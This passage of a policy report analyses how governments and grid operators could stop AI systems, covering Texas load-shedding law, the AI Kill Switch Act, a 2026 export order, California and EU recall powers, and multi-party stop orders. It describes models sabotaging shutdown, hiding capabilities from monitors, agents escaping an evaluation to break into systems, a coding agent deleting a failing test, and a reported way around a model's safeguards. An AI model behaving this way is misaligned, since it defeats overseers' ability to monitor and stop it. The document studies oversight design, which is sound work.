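In 2025 Texas passed a law on disconnecting much larger customers, including data centres. The queue to connect at ERCOT, which runs the grid for most of the state, had reached 474 gigawatts by August 2026, according to DiGangi (2026), in *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*. The law, Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* (2025), contains four separate arrangements for reducing demand.

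| Arrangement | Which customers | What they have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Load shedding | Those connected at transmission voltage after 31 December 2025, with a few exemptions | Accept disconnection through equipment that is in place before they connect |
| Backup power | New or expanded sites above 75 MW whose own generators can supply at least half their demand | Run the generators or use less power |
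| Sites beside existing power plants | New large loads that share a plant's grid connection | Meet conditions that the state regulator sets, which can include reducing demand |
| Paid reductions | Volunteers of at least 75 MW | Use less power after at least 24 hours' notice |

Whether a site is subject to load shedding depends on the voltage and date of its connection, not on the 75 MW threshold. A 75 MW site can run about 50,000 AI chips if each needs 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling. The regulator, the Public Utility Commission of Texas, may lower the threshold.

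Under the backup-power arrangement, ERCOT must first use almost everything available on the market. It may then direct the local utility to require the customer to start its generators or reduce its demand. For load shedding, the utility must consult the customer where feasible, so that the customer can shut down in an orderly way.

The regulator ruled on the third arrangement on 24 July 2026, in a case about a planned 260 MW AI data centre in Armstrong County. The data centre, developed in partnership with Google, would share a grid connection with a wind farm. White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* (2026) reports that in an emergency the data centre must disconnect completely from the grid within 30 minutes of ERCOT's instruction, without compensation. ERCOT should give an hour's notice when practicable.

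The developers objected that a shutdown within 30 minutes could damage servers and destroy unfinished computations. The regulator answered that the developers had accepted this risk in return for a faster connection. AI companies would probably raise the same objection to a pause, and saving work regularly would address much of it. Wilden (2026) reported in *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm* that the regulator's decision could become a template for similar sites.

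This switch can cost the owner income even if no emergency ever happens, because the order bars the data centre from ERCOT's paid programmes for reducing demand.

Other parts of the law were still being worked out in autumn 2026. On 18 September the regulator adopted its standards for connecting large customers, after dropping a non-refundable fee from its March draft. ERCOT has been developing the Large Load Curtailment Manager, a program that forecasts when reserves will run short and sends instructions to selected customers. According to ERCOT's *New Market Facing Functionalities* (2026), the first version would cover only sites beside existing power plants, and sites with backup generators would follow later in the year. ERCOT had not yet formally filed the operating rules and planned to present drafts on 6 October (*Workshop to share proposed operational framework for implementing SB6-related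 Large Load curtailments*, 2026). That was more than 15 months after the law took effect, so a law requiring AI switches would probably also need a year or more before anybody could use them in a coordinated way.

### When everything stops at once

Texas also needs data centres to stay connected during brief grid faults. *Large Electronic Load Ride-Through Requirements* (Gravois, 2026) reports that, over three years, ERCOT saw many large electronic loads suddenly disconnect or cut their consumption during such faults. As these loads grow, such events could make the whole grid unstable. In July 2026 the regulator unanimously adopted rules to prevent cascading power cuts, according to *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online* (Webb, 2026).

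An order that stopped every large data centre in the same second could cause a blackout, whether it cut their electricity or halted their chips. When demand suddenly disappears, generators produce too much power and the frequency rises, the reverse of what happened in Britain.

The authority that ordered a pause would have to coordinate it with the grid operator and probably stagger it. If the grid can safely lose 1,000 MW of demand at a time and needs three minutes to adjust after each step, stopping 10,000 MW of computing would take 27 minutes. The most dangerous jobs could stop first, as long as someone knew where they were running.

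### Could the grid's switch pause AI?

A utility's switch would have some advantages over a switch in a chip. It would work on every chip in the building, including those bought years ago. The owner's software could not block it, because the utility controls it from outside. In Texas, the equipment has to be in place before a new data centre connects to the grid, so new data centres there will already have part of what a pause would require.

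But a data centre with its own generators can keep running when it loses grid power. The backup-power arrangement in Senate Bill 6 lets the owner choose to run them, because ERCOT only wants the site to stop using the grid. In Armstrong County, developers are building 933 MW of gas turbines with no grid connection, more than three times the demand of the data centre in the July order. To pause AI at a site with its own generators, officials would have to stop the generators or cut off their fuel.

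Cutting the power is also a poor way to stop a particular job. It cuts off every customer in the building, and the owner may be able to continue the dangerous job at another site. It does not recall the model, because the weights stay on the disks, but it does erase the chips' working memory, which could include evidence that an audit would need. Thirty minutes' notice would allow staff to save that evidence, but it would also give an uncooperative owner time to move the job elsewhere.

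ERCOT may legally use these powers only to protect the grid. Texas could pass a law extending them to AI, much as the FCC extended wiretap duties to the internet, but data-centre owners would have good reason to object, because they agreed to stop during electricity shortages and were never asked whether they would also stop because of what a model was doing.

Data centre owners could also leave the grid. White & Case suggest that mandatory 30-minute shutdowns may encourage data centres to install long-lasting batteries or build entirely independent power systems. Grid emergencies usually end within hours or days, so owners need only limited backup. If they expected an AI pause lasting months, they would have a much stronger reason to become independent, and Texas could then lose the ability to disconnect them in grid emergencies as well.

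The grid may be more useful for finding data centres than for stopping them. In August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre waiting for a grid connection. Each project must disclose its owners, funding, and power and water use. Projects that refuse could lose access to the grid, according to Patel (2026), in *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*. A government would need a list of large sites and their owners before it could organise any pause, though the audit does not cover what the computers will do. The list would also miss sites that never asked for a connection.

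### Capture-ready power plants

Carbon capture equipment removes carbon dioxide from a power plant's exhaust for underground storage. A capture-ready plant lacks this equipment but has room for it and a design that lets the owner connect it later. A 2009 EU directive required developers of large new plants to assess whether adding carbon capture later would be feasible and, if so, to set aside the space. In England and Wales, developers of plants above 300 MW have had to show since 2009 that they could add carbon capture, according to AECOM's *Decarbonisation Readiness*, a set of technical studies for the British government.

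No plant built under the British rule appears to have been converted. When the UK government later assessed a replacement for the rule, it still expected conversions to happen in future.

Reserving space cost relatively little, but an owner also needed capture equipment, a pipeline and somewhere to store the carbon dioxide, and had little reason to pay for them while releasing the gas was cheaper. In November 2015 the British government cancelled a £1 billion competition meant to fund the country's first large capture projects. Engineers had also designed the Lisbon bridge so that a railway could be added later, but in that case the Portuguese government eventually paid for the addition.

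Critics had predicted that making plants ready for carbon capture would become a substitute for installing it. In 2008 the House of Commons Environmental Audit Committee warned that the mere possibility of carbon capture should not make coal plants without it look environmentally acceptable. The UK Energy Research Centre (UKERC) defended capture-ready design as a set of practical steps that could prevent a new plant from locking in decades of emissions.

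The lack of conversions supports the critics but doesn't prove them right. If the government would have approved the same plants anyway, the rule did little harm and kept conversion possible. If some plants won approval only because they were capture-ready, the rule increased emissions. The same question arises for AI if a promise to install a switch later helps a company get permission to build a data centre now.

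The British rule also prepared plants only for carbon capture. By 2021 the UK government recognised that the rule limited plant owners' choices by ignoring conversion to hydrogen. The replacement, called decarbonisation readiness, allows for either technology and covers plants that undergo substantial refurbishment. Developers could avoid the 2009 rule altogether by building a plant of 299 MW, just below the threshold.

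A capture-ready plant only makes a retrofit easier. It is not a latent option, because the capture equipment has not been built. Developers could prepare a data centre for audits in the same way, by leaving space beside its network cables for inspectors' taps and giving each hall its own power meter. This would cost very little during construction. To avoid the British outcome, the law could also require the owner to set the money aside in advance and install the taps by a deadline, such as six months after an order.

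### Cost, testing and triggers

The three designs differ most in how much of the work is complete before an emergency.

| | Load shedding | Remote disconnection | Capture-ready plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| What exists in advance | Working relays | Working switches, though Texas was still drafting operating rules | Space and a design |
| Main cost | Power cuts for whoever is in the block | Protecting the switches, and interruptions for the customer | Almost the whole cost comes at conversion |
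| Testing | Engineers can test each relay, but not the full effect | Operators can run drills at individual sites | Nobody can test equipment that does not exist |
| Trigger | Automatic, at a set frequency | A person or program sends an order | The owner or government decides to invest |
| Protection for essential users | None in the British rules of 2019 | Exemptions for some critical customers in Texas | Not relevant |

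Load shedding is cheap partly because the grid operator seldom has to rely on it. E3C reported that in 2018–19 the British operator spent more than £270 million, paid for through customers' bills, on reserves and other services that correct the frequency before any relay acts. It recommended comparing the cost of larger reserves with the cost of rare power cuts. AI companies face a similar choice between spending more on monitoring and containment and accepting that they must stop their models more often.

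Testing each part separately is not enough. An engineer can feed a relay a false frequency signal and check that it responds, without cutting anybody off. But this test would not have shown how many generators were in the part of the network that the relay disconnects. In 2019 most network companies recorded the output of these generators only every half hour, so Ofgem could not later establish exactly which ones had dropped out. AI operators would learn more by stopping a whole data centre hall during a quiet period and recording which services failed.

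A human trigger is better when the order depends on judgement or the customer needs time to prepare. Texas can allow 30 minutes because ERCOT can often forecast a shortage. Britain had about a minute in 2019, which was too short to consult 1.15 million customers. Using both human and automatic triggers, as the two grids do, would also make sense for AI. People could order a planned pause, while an automatic trigger could stop an agent that was already breaking into other computers.

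### Who is cut off last

A priority list, which ranks customers by how long they should keep their power or their AI services, is harder to write than it seems. In January 2020 E3C found that Britain had no agreed definition of an essential service, and it gave itself until the end of March to write one. The network companies also differed widely in how much they considered hospitals and similar sites when choosing which areas to cut off first.

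The list of customers protected from power cuts cannot be very long, because British network companies must be able to shed at least 60 per cent of demand in England and Wales. Each customer added to the list also makes the rest more likely to be cut off.

The Texas law exempts critical industrial customers and critical natural gas facilities from its new load-shedding duty. During the winter storm of February 2021, power cuts in Texas hit some of these gas facilities, which then supplied less fuel to gas-fired power plants. An AI priority list should likewise begin with whatever people need to end the emergency, including the systems that monitor AI agents and those that defend computer networks.

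A list of critical customers is useful only if the switches can disconnect others without disconnecting them. British relays could not cut power to the streets around a hospital without cutting off the hospital too. A cloud host can suspend a single account, but someone cutting power to a data centre can at best choose which halls to shut down. Hosts could solve this by keeping critical customers in separate halls with their own power supply, which they would have to arrange before an emergency.

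Exempting a whole organisation, such as a hospital, could also keep a dangerous agent running in its account. The priority list should therefore name specific services and the models they use. Those services still need a fallback model or a manual procedure, because the model they depend on may be the one that has to stop.

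## Who may order an intervention, and on what evidence

A load-shedding relay needs nobody's permission to act, because engineers have already fixed the frequency at which it trips. A person has to order most interventions in AI, and building the switch doesn't settle when that person may use it. Somebody has to write rules that supply four things:

- *A trigger*: the event, evidence or order that permits the intervention.
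- *An authority*: the person or body that decides.
- *A limit*: which systems the order may reach, how severely and for how long.
- *A way back*: how the owner can contest the order, and how the system restarts.

### A withdrawal under export law

In June 2026, the Commerce Department used a law that Congress had written for other purposes to bar all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which led Anthropic to withdraw the models from everyone. The order applied even to foreign nationals who worked for Anthropic, as Rozenshtein recounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

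The legal basis was most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under that law, the department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. It had often used such letters to block sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) reports that the government published neither the Anthropic order nor its reasons, and calls the order's breadth unprecedented.

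Rozenshtein, a law professor, considers the authority plausible but uncertain. Sending a model's weights abroad fits the usual idea of an export. But Anthropic's customers never receive the weights, and it is far from clear that using a model over the internet counts. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many of its members thought the existing law did not cover it.

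The trigger was a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said the method could produce a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method had revealed a few minor flaws that the government already knew about and other public models could find. No independent body decided who was right.

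Without a published standard, outsiders could not tell whether the government would have treated another company the same way. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, so some people suspected that the order was a punishment. All software has vulnerabilities, and R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* asks whether the government can now shut down an American AI company whenever somebody reports one. According to CEPA, a foreign-policy think tank, the withdrawal also hurt people using the models to defend computer networks.

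Anthropic negotiated an end to the controls on its two models. On 26 June the government allowed a limited group of vetted users access to Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026). This took eighteen days, which is faster than most lawsuits, but the timing depended on the goodwill of the department that had issued the order.

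Anthropic didn't object to such a power in principle. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued days before the letter arrived that the government should be able to block a model if an outside assessment found the risks unacceptable. He also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The June order came with no such assessment or protection.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

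The AI Kill Switch Act followed on 23 July. Rep. Ted Lieu's office presented it as a response to both the export order and the break-in at Hugging Face. The U.S. House of Representatives bill would apply to a company that meets three tests:

- It operates an AI system whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing, at US cloud prices.
- It offers that system to others through an interface or a hosted service.
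- It earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year, counting the revenue of related companies.

The revenue test can be read as applying to each model separately or to all of a company's large models together. On the first reading, a company's newest and probably most capable model would be exempt for months, because it earned nothing in the previous calendar year. On the second, the big developers are covered throughout. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which would revise the definitions of covered companies and systems every year, could settle the question.

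A covered company would need the technical ability to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. DHS must also consider requiring gentler steps, under a "deployment-corrections framework" whose name resembles that of the proposal by O'Brien and colleagues.

The trigger for a government order is a "covered incident", which can be any of four things:

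- Somebody or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and at least 10 people die or the damage reaches $100 million.
- The system hides a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

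The last of these could apply broadly. Its examples are serious, such as a model that gains access to its own weights without permission. But a coding agent that deletes a failing test, when its operator wanted the program repaired, is also pursuing an unintended goal. The main protection against overreaction is that any order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident.

An intervention under the bill would go as follows:

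1. The company reports the incident to DHS within 15 days of becoming aware of it.
2. The Secretary of Homeland Security consults the Commerce Secretary and the head of national intelligence, decides whether there has been a covered incident and, if so, may order the company to act.
3. The company preserves the model's weights and operating data, warns users as far as practicable, and confirms that it has carried out the order.
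4. DHS checks compliance through an audit, an inspection or another forensic review. The Secretary also reports to Congress on the decision and the actions ordered.
5. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails.
6. The company has 60 days from the order to ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review it.

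A request for reconsideration doesn't suspend the order. This is sensible in an emergency, since a company could otherwise keep a dangerous model running for a week by filing a petition. But a mistaken order could stop a service for a week before the company got an answer, and it might get none. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no test for lifting it. An order that lapsed after, say, 72 hours unless the Secretary renewed it would protect the public almost as well, and the government would have to justify each extension.

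A company that defies an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day. That maximum is about 15 times the daily revenue from models of a company that only just meets the revenue test, which is about $1.4 million. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue earns about $137 million a day, so it would lose only about 15 per cent of its daily revenue. The largest developers probably have more to fear from the Attorney General's power to ask a court to enforce the law.

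The bill is weakest at ensuring that the switch works. Other violations carry fines of up to $2 million a day, but a technical defect does not count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. A company whose switch failed during an emergency might avoid a fine by repairing it in that time. The bill doesn't explicitly require drills, which would find such defects earlier. DHS would have 90 days after enactment to write the mandatory rules and 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting a system down, so companies could have to comply for three months before they saw the standards.

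In October, Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objected that lawmakers wanted kill switches while it remained "dangerously unclear" who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. The AI Kill Switch Act names an official, so the objection about who would use them applies less to it than to the June order. But that official is a member of the president's cabinet, and the two others only have to be consulted. The objection about what would be shut off is stronger, because an order can range from suspending one account to shutting down a model that millions of people use. DHS must consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes its rules, but the bill doesn't specify how the Secretary should weigh that risk in an emergency. The objection about when an order would be justified is also hard to answer while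 the deleted test and the stolen weights fall under the same definition.

Opinion polls can't resolve these objections. In an AI Policy Institute poll cited by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 86 per cent of voters supported requiring a guaranteed ability to shut AI systems down, but a voter can support that ability and still distrust every official who might control it.

### Testing the Act on the July break-in

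The Act might not have applied to the break-in that its sponsors cite. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that a covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming is deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The break-in began during an internal OpenAI evaluation that prompted models to attempt advanced cyberattacks.

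DHS could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so the exemption ended when the agents escaped. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could argue that the evaluation was still structured after the company lost control of it. Judges would settle the question long after the emergency. Congress could avoid the dispute by exempting tests only while the system stays inside the test environment.

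Internal models are another gap in the bill. The agents used a model that OpenAI had not yet released, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The bill would cover OpenAI because of its public products, and on a broad reading the government could act on any of the company's large models. On a narrow reading, the government could act only on models that a company sells. A developer that sold nothing and used its models only for its own research would not be covered on either reading, even if it had the most capable model.

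DHS could close this gap when it revises the definitions of covered companies and systems. It cannot revise the definition of a covered incident, so only Congress could change the exemption for testing.

The Act also makes the Secretary wait until an incident has occurred before issuing an order. By the time the public learned of the break-in, an order could have preserved records and prevented a repeat, but it couldn't have prevented the intrusion. The Secretary could still act before anyone is hurt in some cases, because a model that subverts its monitoring has already caused a covered incident. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, who supports the bill, said it would let the government act on a "credible risk" of catastrophe. In the text, that phrase describes the graduated steps a company may have to be able to take, and doesn't extend the government's power to issue orders.

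The Act would not clearly have authorised the June withdrawal either. A way around a model's safeguards counts as a covered incident only if the model does serious damage or pursues a goal of its own, and the Amazon researchers were probably doing structured testing anyway. The Act would also leave export law unchanged, so the government could send another unpublished letter if it wanted to stop a model in similar circumstances.

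In late November the bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, Broadband Breakfast reported. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) described kill-switch bills as still in committee in December. If the bill does not pass before a new Congress convenes in January 2027, it will lapse and Lieu will have to introduce it again.

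Two other federal proposals would give the government a similar power. In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let it block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). On 19 November, three House members from both parties released the outline of a SAFE AI Act, with emergency authority to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that such a phrase calls for judgement and specifies no measurement. That is a fair criticism of an outline, but hardly anybody has proposed a measurement that would work. The deaths and dollars in Lieu's bill are easy to count, but only after the harm has happened.

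### From veto to shutdown power in California

California considered a kill switch two years before Congress did. Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers, before training a large model, to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of it, according to the California Legislature's digest. The requirement would therefore have covered unreleased models. But the bill gave no official the power to order a shutdown directly, and the state would have had to go to court to get one.

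Newsom argued that the bill would curtail innovation, CalMatters reported. In his veto message he also objected to singling out the most expensive models, since smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He then convened a group of experts, whose 2025 report supported protecting whistleblowers but did not mention a kill switch, according to TechRepublic's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say*.

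The incidents of summer 2026 revived the idea. On 18 September Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which gave a state agency until 16 November to recommend changes to the law. The agency had to consider, among other changes, a kill switch for frontier models (the most advanced ones), with an independent organisation continually verifying that the switch works. The federal bill lacks this check. However, the state has until May 2027 to publish criteria for approving verifiers, so there may be none approved until well into that year.

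The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, describes several layers of intervention rather than a simple on-off switch, according to Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026). Companies would have to write procedures for containing and shutting down their models, have those procedures verified, and demonstrate that they can carry them out. If a company refused to contain a dangerous system, the state could order a shutdown (Lost Coast Outpost, *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases*, 2026). The state could also cap the use of AI to develop more powerful AI, according to the Governor of California's announcement.

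The advantage of letting the company act first is that its engineers know which job to stop and what else depends on it. But the company can delay without refusing by repeatedly asking for more information while the agent keeps running. A bill could fix this by treating silence as refusal after a set time, such as one hour.

The report would also shorten the deadline for reporting most critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, and would keep the 24-hour deadline for imminent catastrophic risks. Under the federal bill, a government might not learn of an incident until two weeks later, when it could still investigate but would have little chance of mounting an emergency response.

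None of this is law. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them on "real shutdown authority". Congress could restrict whatever they pass. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, another bipartisan federal bill, would stop states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. In November one of its sponsors published a revised summary of the bill, under which more protective state laws would remain in force, but no revised text had appeared by the end of the month.

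### The European Commission's power to recall

Under Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Commission has been able to enforce this power since 2 August 2026. Although the Act calls the measure a request, a provider that ignores it risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum is €1.5 billion.

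The Commission can first evaluate the model itself, for instance after an alert from its scientific panel. It can also open a "structured dialogue" with the provider and give legal force to any promises the provider makes. This procedure suits a model with a persistent fault much better than an agent that is breaking into a hospital's computers.

Oddly, the Commission faces a looser legal test for demanding a recall than for demanding that a provider reduce a risk. The milder demand requires a "serious and substantiated concern" arising from an evaluation, whereas the Commission can demand a recall if it finds the measure "necessary and appropriate". EU courts would presumably still require a recall to be proportionate, but providers can learn little from the text about what evidence would be enough.

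The four regimes differ on nearly every point.

| | June 2026 export order | AI Kill Switch Act | California's recommendations | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | Lifted on 30 June | In committee | Awaiting a bill | In force |
| Trigger | A reported way around safeguards | A covered incident has occurred | An emergency in which the company refuses to act | The Commission finds a recall necessary and appropriate |
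| Authority | Commerce Department | Secretary of Homeland Security | State officials | European Commission |
| Limit | None published | Proportionate action, with no end date | For the legislature to set | Models on the EU market |
| Way back | Negotiation | Reconsideration, then an appeals court | For the legislature to set | Binding promises, or the EU courts |

### How much evidence an order needs

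A single alert is weak evidence when real danger is rare, even if the monitoring is good. Suppose companies run a million AI jobs, of which 100 are dangerous. The monitoring catches 90 per cent of the dangerous jobs and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones. It will flag 90 dangerous jobs and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1 per cent of its alerts are genuine.

A second check that is equally accurate and fully independent changes this greatly.

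| Checks that must all agree | Dangerous jobs caught, out of 100 | Harmless jobs flagged | Share of alerts that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 2 | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| 3 | 73 | 1 | 99% |

Each extra check required before an intervention means some real dangers will be missed, so the amount of evidence needed should depend on what the order does. One alert can justify pausing one job for half an hour, since 10,000 such pauses among a million jobs are tolerable, but not withdrawing a model from everyone. A government could set in law how many independent sources each level of intervention requires, with a faster route for simple facts, such as a model reaching an outside network without permission.

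Independent evidence is hard to get. Under the federal bill, the government would usually learn of an incident from the company responsible, although it could also demand documents and testimony. In June the evidence came from Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing. A staff member of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, told the California Senate that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the AI companies, Lost Coast Outpost reports. The November report suggests that state officials, rather than the companies, might choose who evaluates which model, and that auditors who aren't independent enough might lose their licences.

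### Requiring several signatures

Multi-party authorisation requires more than one party to approve a stop order. Suppose a model's developer, its cloud host, a federal agency, a judge and an independent auditor each hold a separate private key. Those who agree to stop the model use their keys to sign an order that specifies the model and how long to stop it. The system that controls the model stops it only if the order has at least three valid signatures.

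If stopping the model requires several key holders but not all of them, no single corrupt official or stolen key can stop it, and no single holder can keep it running by refusing. CALEA, the 1994 wiretap law, applies a simple version of this idea by requiring a carrier's employee to activate each lawful wiretap inside the carrier's switching premises.

The number of signatures required determines whether a wrongful order or a failure to act in an emergency is more likely. Suppose each holder has a 5 per cent chance per year of signing a wrongful order, whether through theft, pressure or bad judgement, and a 90 per cent chance of being reachable and willing to sign in a real emergency. If the holders are independent, the results are as follows.

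| Signatures needed out of five | Chance of a wrongful stop in a year | Chance that a justified stop fails | Refusals that block a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 0.001% | 5 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.05% | 4 |
| 3 | 0.12% | 0.9% | 3 |
| 4 | 0.003% | 8% | 2 |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 41% | 1 |

Moving from three signatures to four makes a wrongful stop about forty times less likely, but a justified stop becomes nearly ten times more likely to fail. In general:

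refusals that block a stop = number of holders − signatures needed + 1

The right number of signatures depends on whether a wrongful stop or a missed one does more harm. If a wrongful stop interrupts service for a few hours and a missed one kills people, two signatures might be enough. Four would be safer for an order that would stop every large data centre in a country.

The key holders' independence matters more than their number. If a president can dismiss three of the five holders, and has a 5 per cent chance of pressuring all three into signing a wrongful order, the chance of a wrongful stop is at least 5 per cent, not 0.12 per cent. The three officials in the AI Kill Switch Act all serve under the president, so even requiring all three to sign would provide little protection against a president who wanted to punish a company, and much less than a judge would.

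Signatures also take time. If each of five holders is equally likely to respond at any moment within an hour, the first signature arrives after 10 minutes on average, the third after 30 and the fifth after 50. A fast agent could do a lot of damage in half an hour. The company should therefore be able to pause its own jobs immediately, without any signatures. The government should need several signatures for an order that the company opposes or that lasts more than a few days.

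The same technique can control permission to start. A 2024 proposal would have required several parties to approve potentially risky training runs, according to a summary on Slashdot. If starting a run required three of five signatures, any three holders could block it by not signing. This protects better against reckless training, but it is an active control, because developers would need permission from the first day.

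An American federal system could also produce the opposite of multi-party authorisation. If each of the fifty states could separately order a developer to shut down its model everywhere, an order from any one of them would be enough. If each state had a 1 per cent chance of issuing a mistaken order in a given year, the chance of at least one that year would be 39 per cent. Lieu has asked the industry whether it wants "the federal government to do it" or fifty states. A reasonable compromise would let a state stop a model only for users within its borders, although a developer whose computers were all in that state might still have to stop everywhere.

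### A joint halt between rival states

Multi-party authorisation works poorly between rival states. If the United States and China each held a key and a halt required both keys, they could stop a rogue agent that threatened them equally. But neither could stop the other from cheating, since the cheater would refuse to use its key. If one key were enough, each could shut down the other's data centres in a crisis, so neither would agree to install the switch.

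Adding neutral countries doesn't remove the problem. If the other three keys belonged to the European Union, India and Brazil, and a halt needed three signatures, the United States or China could join with two of them to stop every data centre in the other's territory without its consent. Requiring both great powers to sign every halt would reassure them, but it would restore the veto. Any rule must either let a great power block a halt or let others impose one on it, and governments that fear losing a war will almost certainly insist on being able to block.

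It is more realistic for each country to keep control over halting its own data centres and to agree with the other on which events would require a halt. After such an event, both governments would order a halt on their own territory, and inspectors or monitoring devices would check that computing had stopped. If one side kept running, the other would restart. With weekly checks, a country that cheated could gain about a week of computing before being discovered, which is 7 per cent of a 100-day training run.

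The two sides could reduce that gain by stopping in stages. If checks were weekly and each side halted a tenth of its capacity, then waited for confirmation before halting the next tenth, a cheater would gain at most a week's use of that tenth. But a complete halt would take ten weeks, so this works for a planned slowdown but is too slow to use against an escaped agent.

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran included a way around the Security Council veto. Under its "snapback" clause, UN sanctions would return 30 days after a complaint unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so a permanent member that vetoed the vote would bring the sanctions back. Britain, France and Germany used the clause in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the following month despite objections from Russia and China. An AI agreement could likewise make a halt automatic after a formal complaint unless the members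 voted to continue. But a country that was behind could complain just to slow the leader, so the clause would need to penalize false complaints. The UN sanctions also applied only to Iran, whereas an AI halt would apply to the great powers that had agreed to it.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a treaty, backed by a coalition led by the United States and China, that would limit the size of training runs and restrict dangerous research, with chip tracking and inspections to check compliance. They acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist. The treaty would be an active control because its limits would apply as soon as it took effect. In a latent version, governments would sign now and build the inspection system, but the limits would stay suspended until an agreed trigger. This version might be easier to sign, but governments would have to agree on the trigger in advance,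 which is probably as hard as agreeing on a halt.

In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, Koh and Walton (2026) call for urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that governments can constrain the development of frontier AI in ways that others can verify and independently audit. If they are right, rivals could agree on inspections before they agree on what should trigger an intervention, and each would know more about the other's capacity to stop when either wanted to.

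Most countries would hold no key under any of these arrangements. When Anthropic withdrew its models in June, users in Europe lost access because of an American order that European governments could neither approve nor appeal. The EU can order a recall from its own market, but it can't order a foreign company to keep serving that market. A joint agreement could at least require advance notice to countries affected by a planned halt, so that their hospitals and power companies have time to switch to a fallback.

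## Whether a switch that nobody uses changes anything

A switch that nobody uses can still affect people, because they respond to what somebody might do with it. A tenant whose landlord keeps a spare key may move their diary somewhere safer, even if the landlord never comes in.

These reactions affect the case for building options early. In the worked example, building the option costs 10 units, and doing so is no longer worthwhile if the option's effects while unused cost more than 3 units.

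### Buyers who don't want a switch

Nvidia, which designs most of the world's advanced AI chips, rejected all built-in switches in August 2025. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, it argued that they would give hackers a single point of attack and damage trust in American technology. It compared a chip with such a switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. It did not object to optional software that the user controls, such as the features that find or erase a lost phone.

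Much of Nvidia's statement is about switches that work without the owner's knowledge, but the owner knows about a latent option by definition. Nvidia also objected to any hardware switch that the owner cannot control, and telling the owner about the switch doesn't address that objection. The software Nvidia prefers would help a company stop its own agents, but an unwilling owner could turn it off.

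Nvidia had a commercial reason to be emphatic. Fortune (2025) reported that China's internet regulator had summoned the company on 31 July 2025 to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, a chip Nvidia sold in China. In its notice, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), the regulator said that American lawmakers wanted tracking features in exported chips and that American experts had described tracking and remote shutdown as mature technologies, but it did not identify a backdoor. Nvidia replied that its chips gave nobody remote access or control.

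The proposal alone therefore caused trouble for the seller, before anyone had built a switch. Geopolitechs explains that a summons, though not a penalty, can lead to a formal security review. When the American memory-chip maker Micron failed such a review in May 2023, some operators of critical infrastructure in China had to stop using its products, and other Chinese companies became wary of it. But China also had other reasons to discourage foreign chips. Ten days before the summons, its Ministry of State Security had suggested that people in sensitive posts use domestic ones. The episode doesn't show how many buyers a switch alone would put off.

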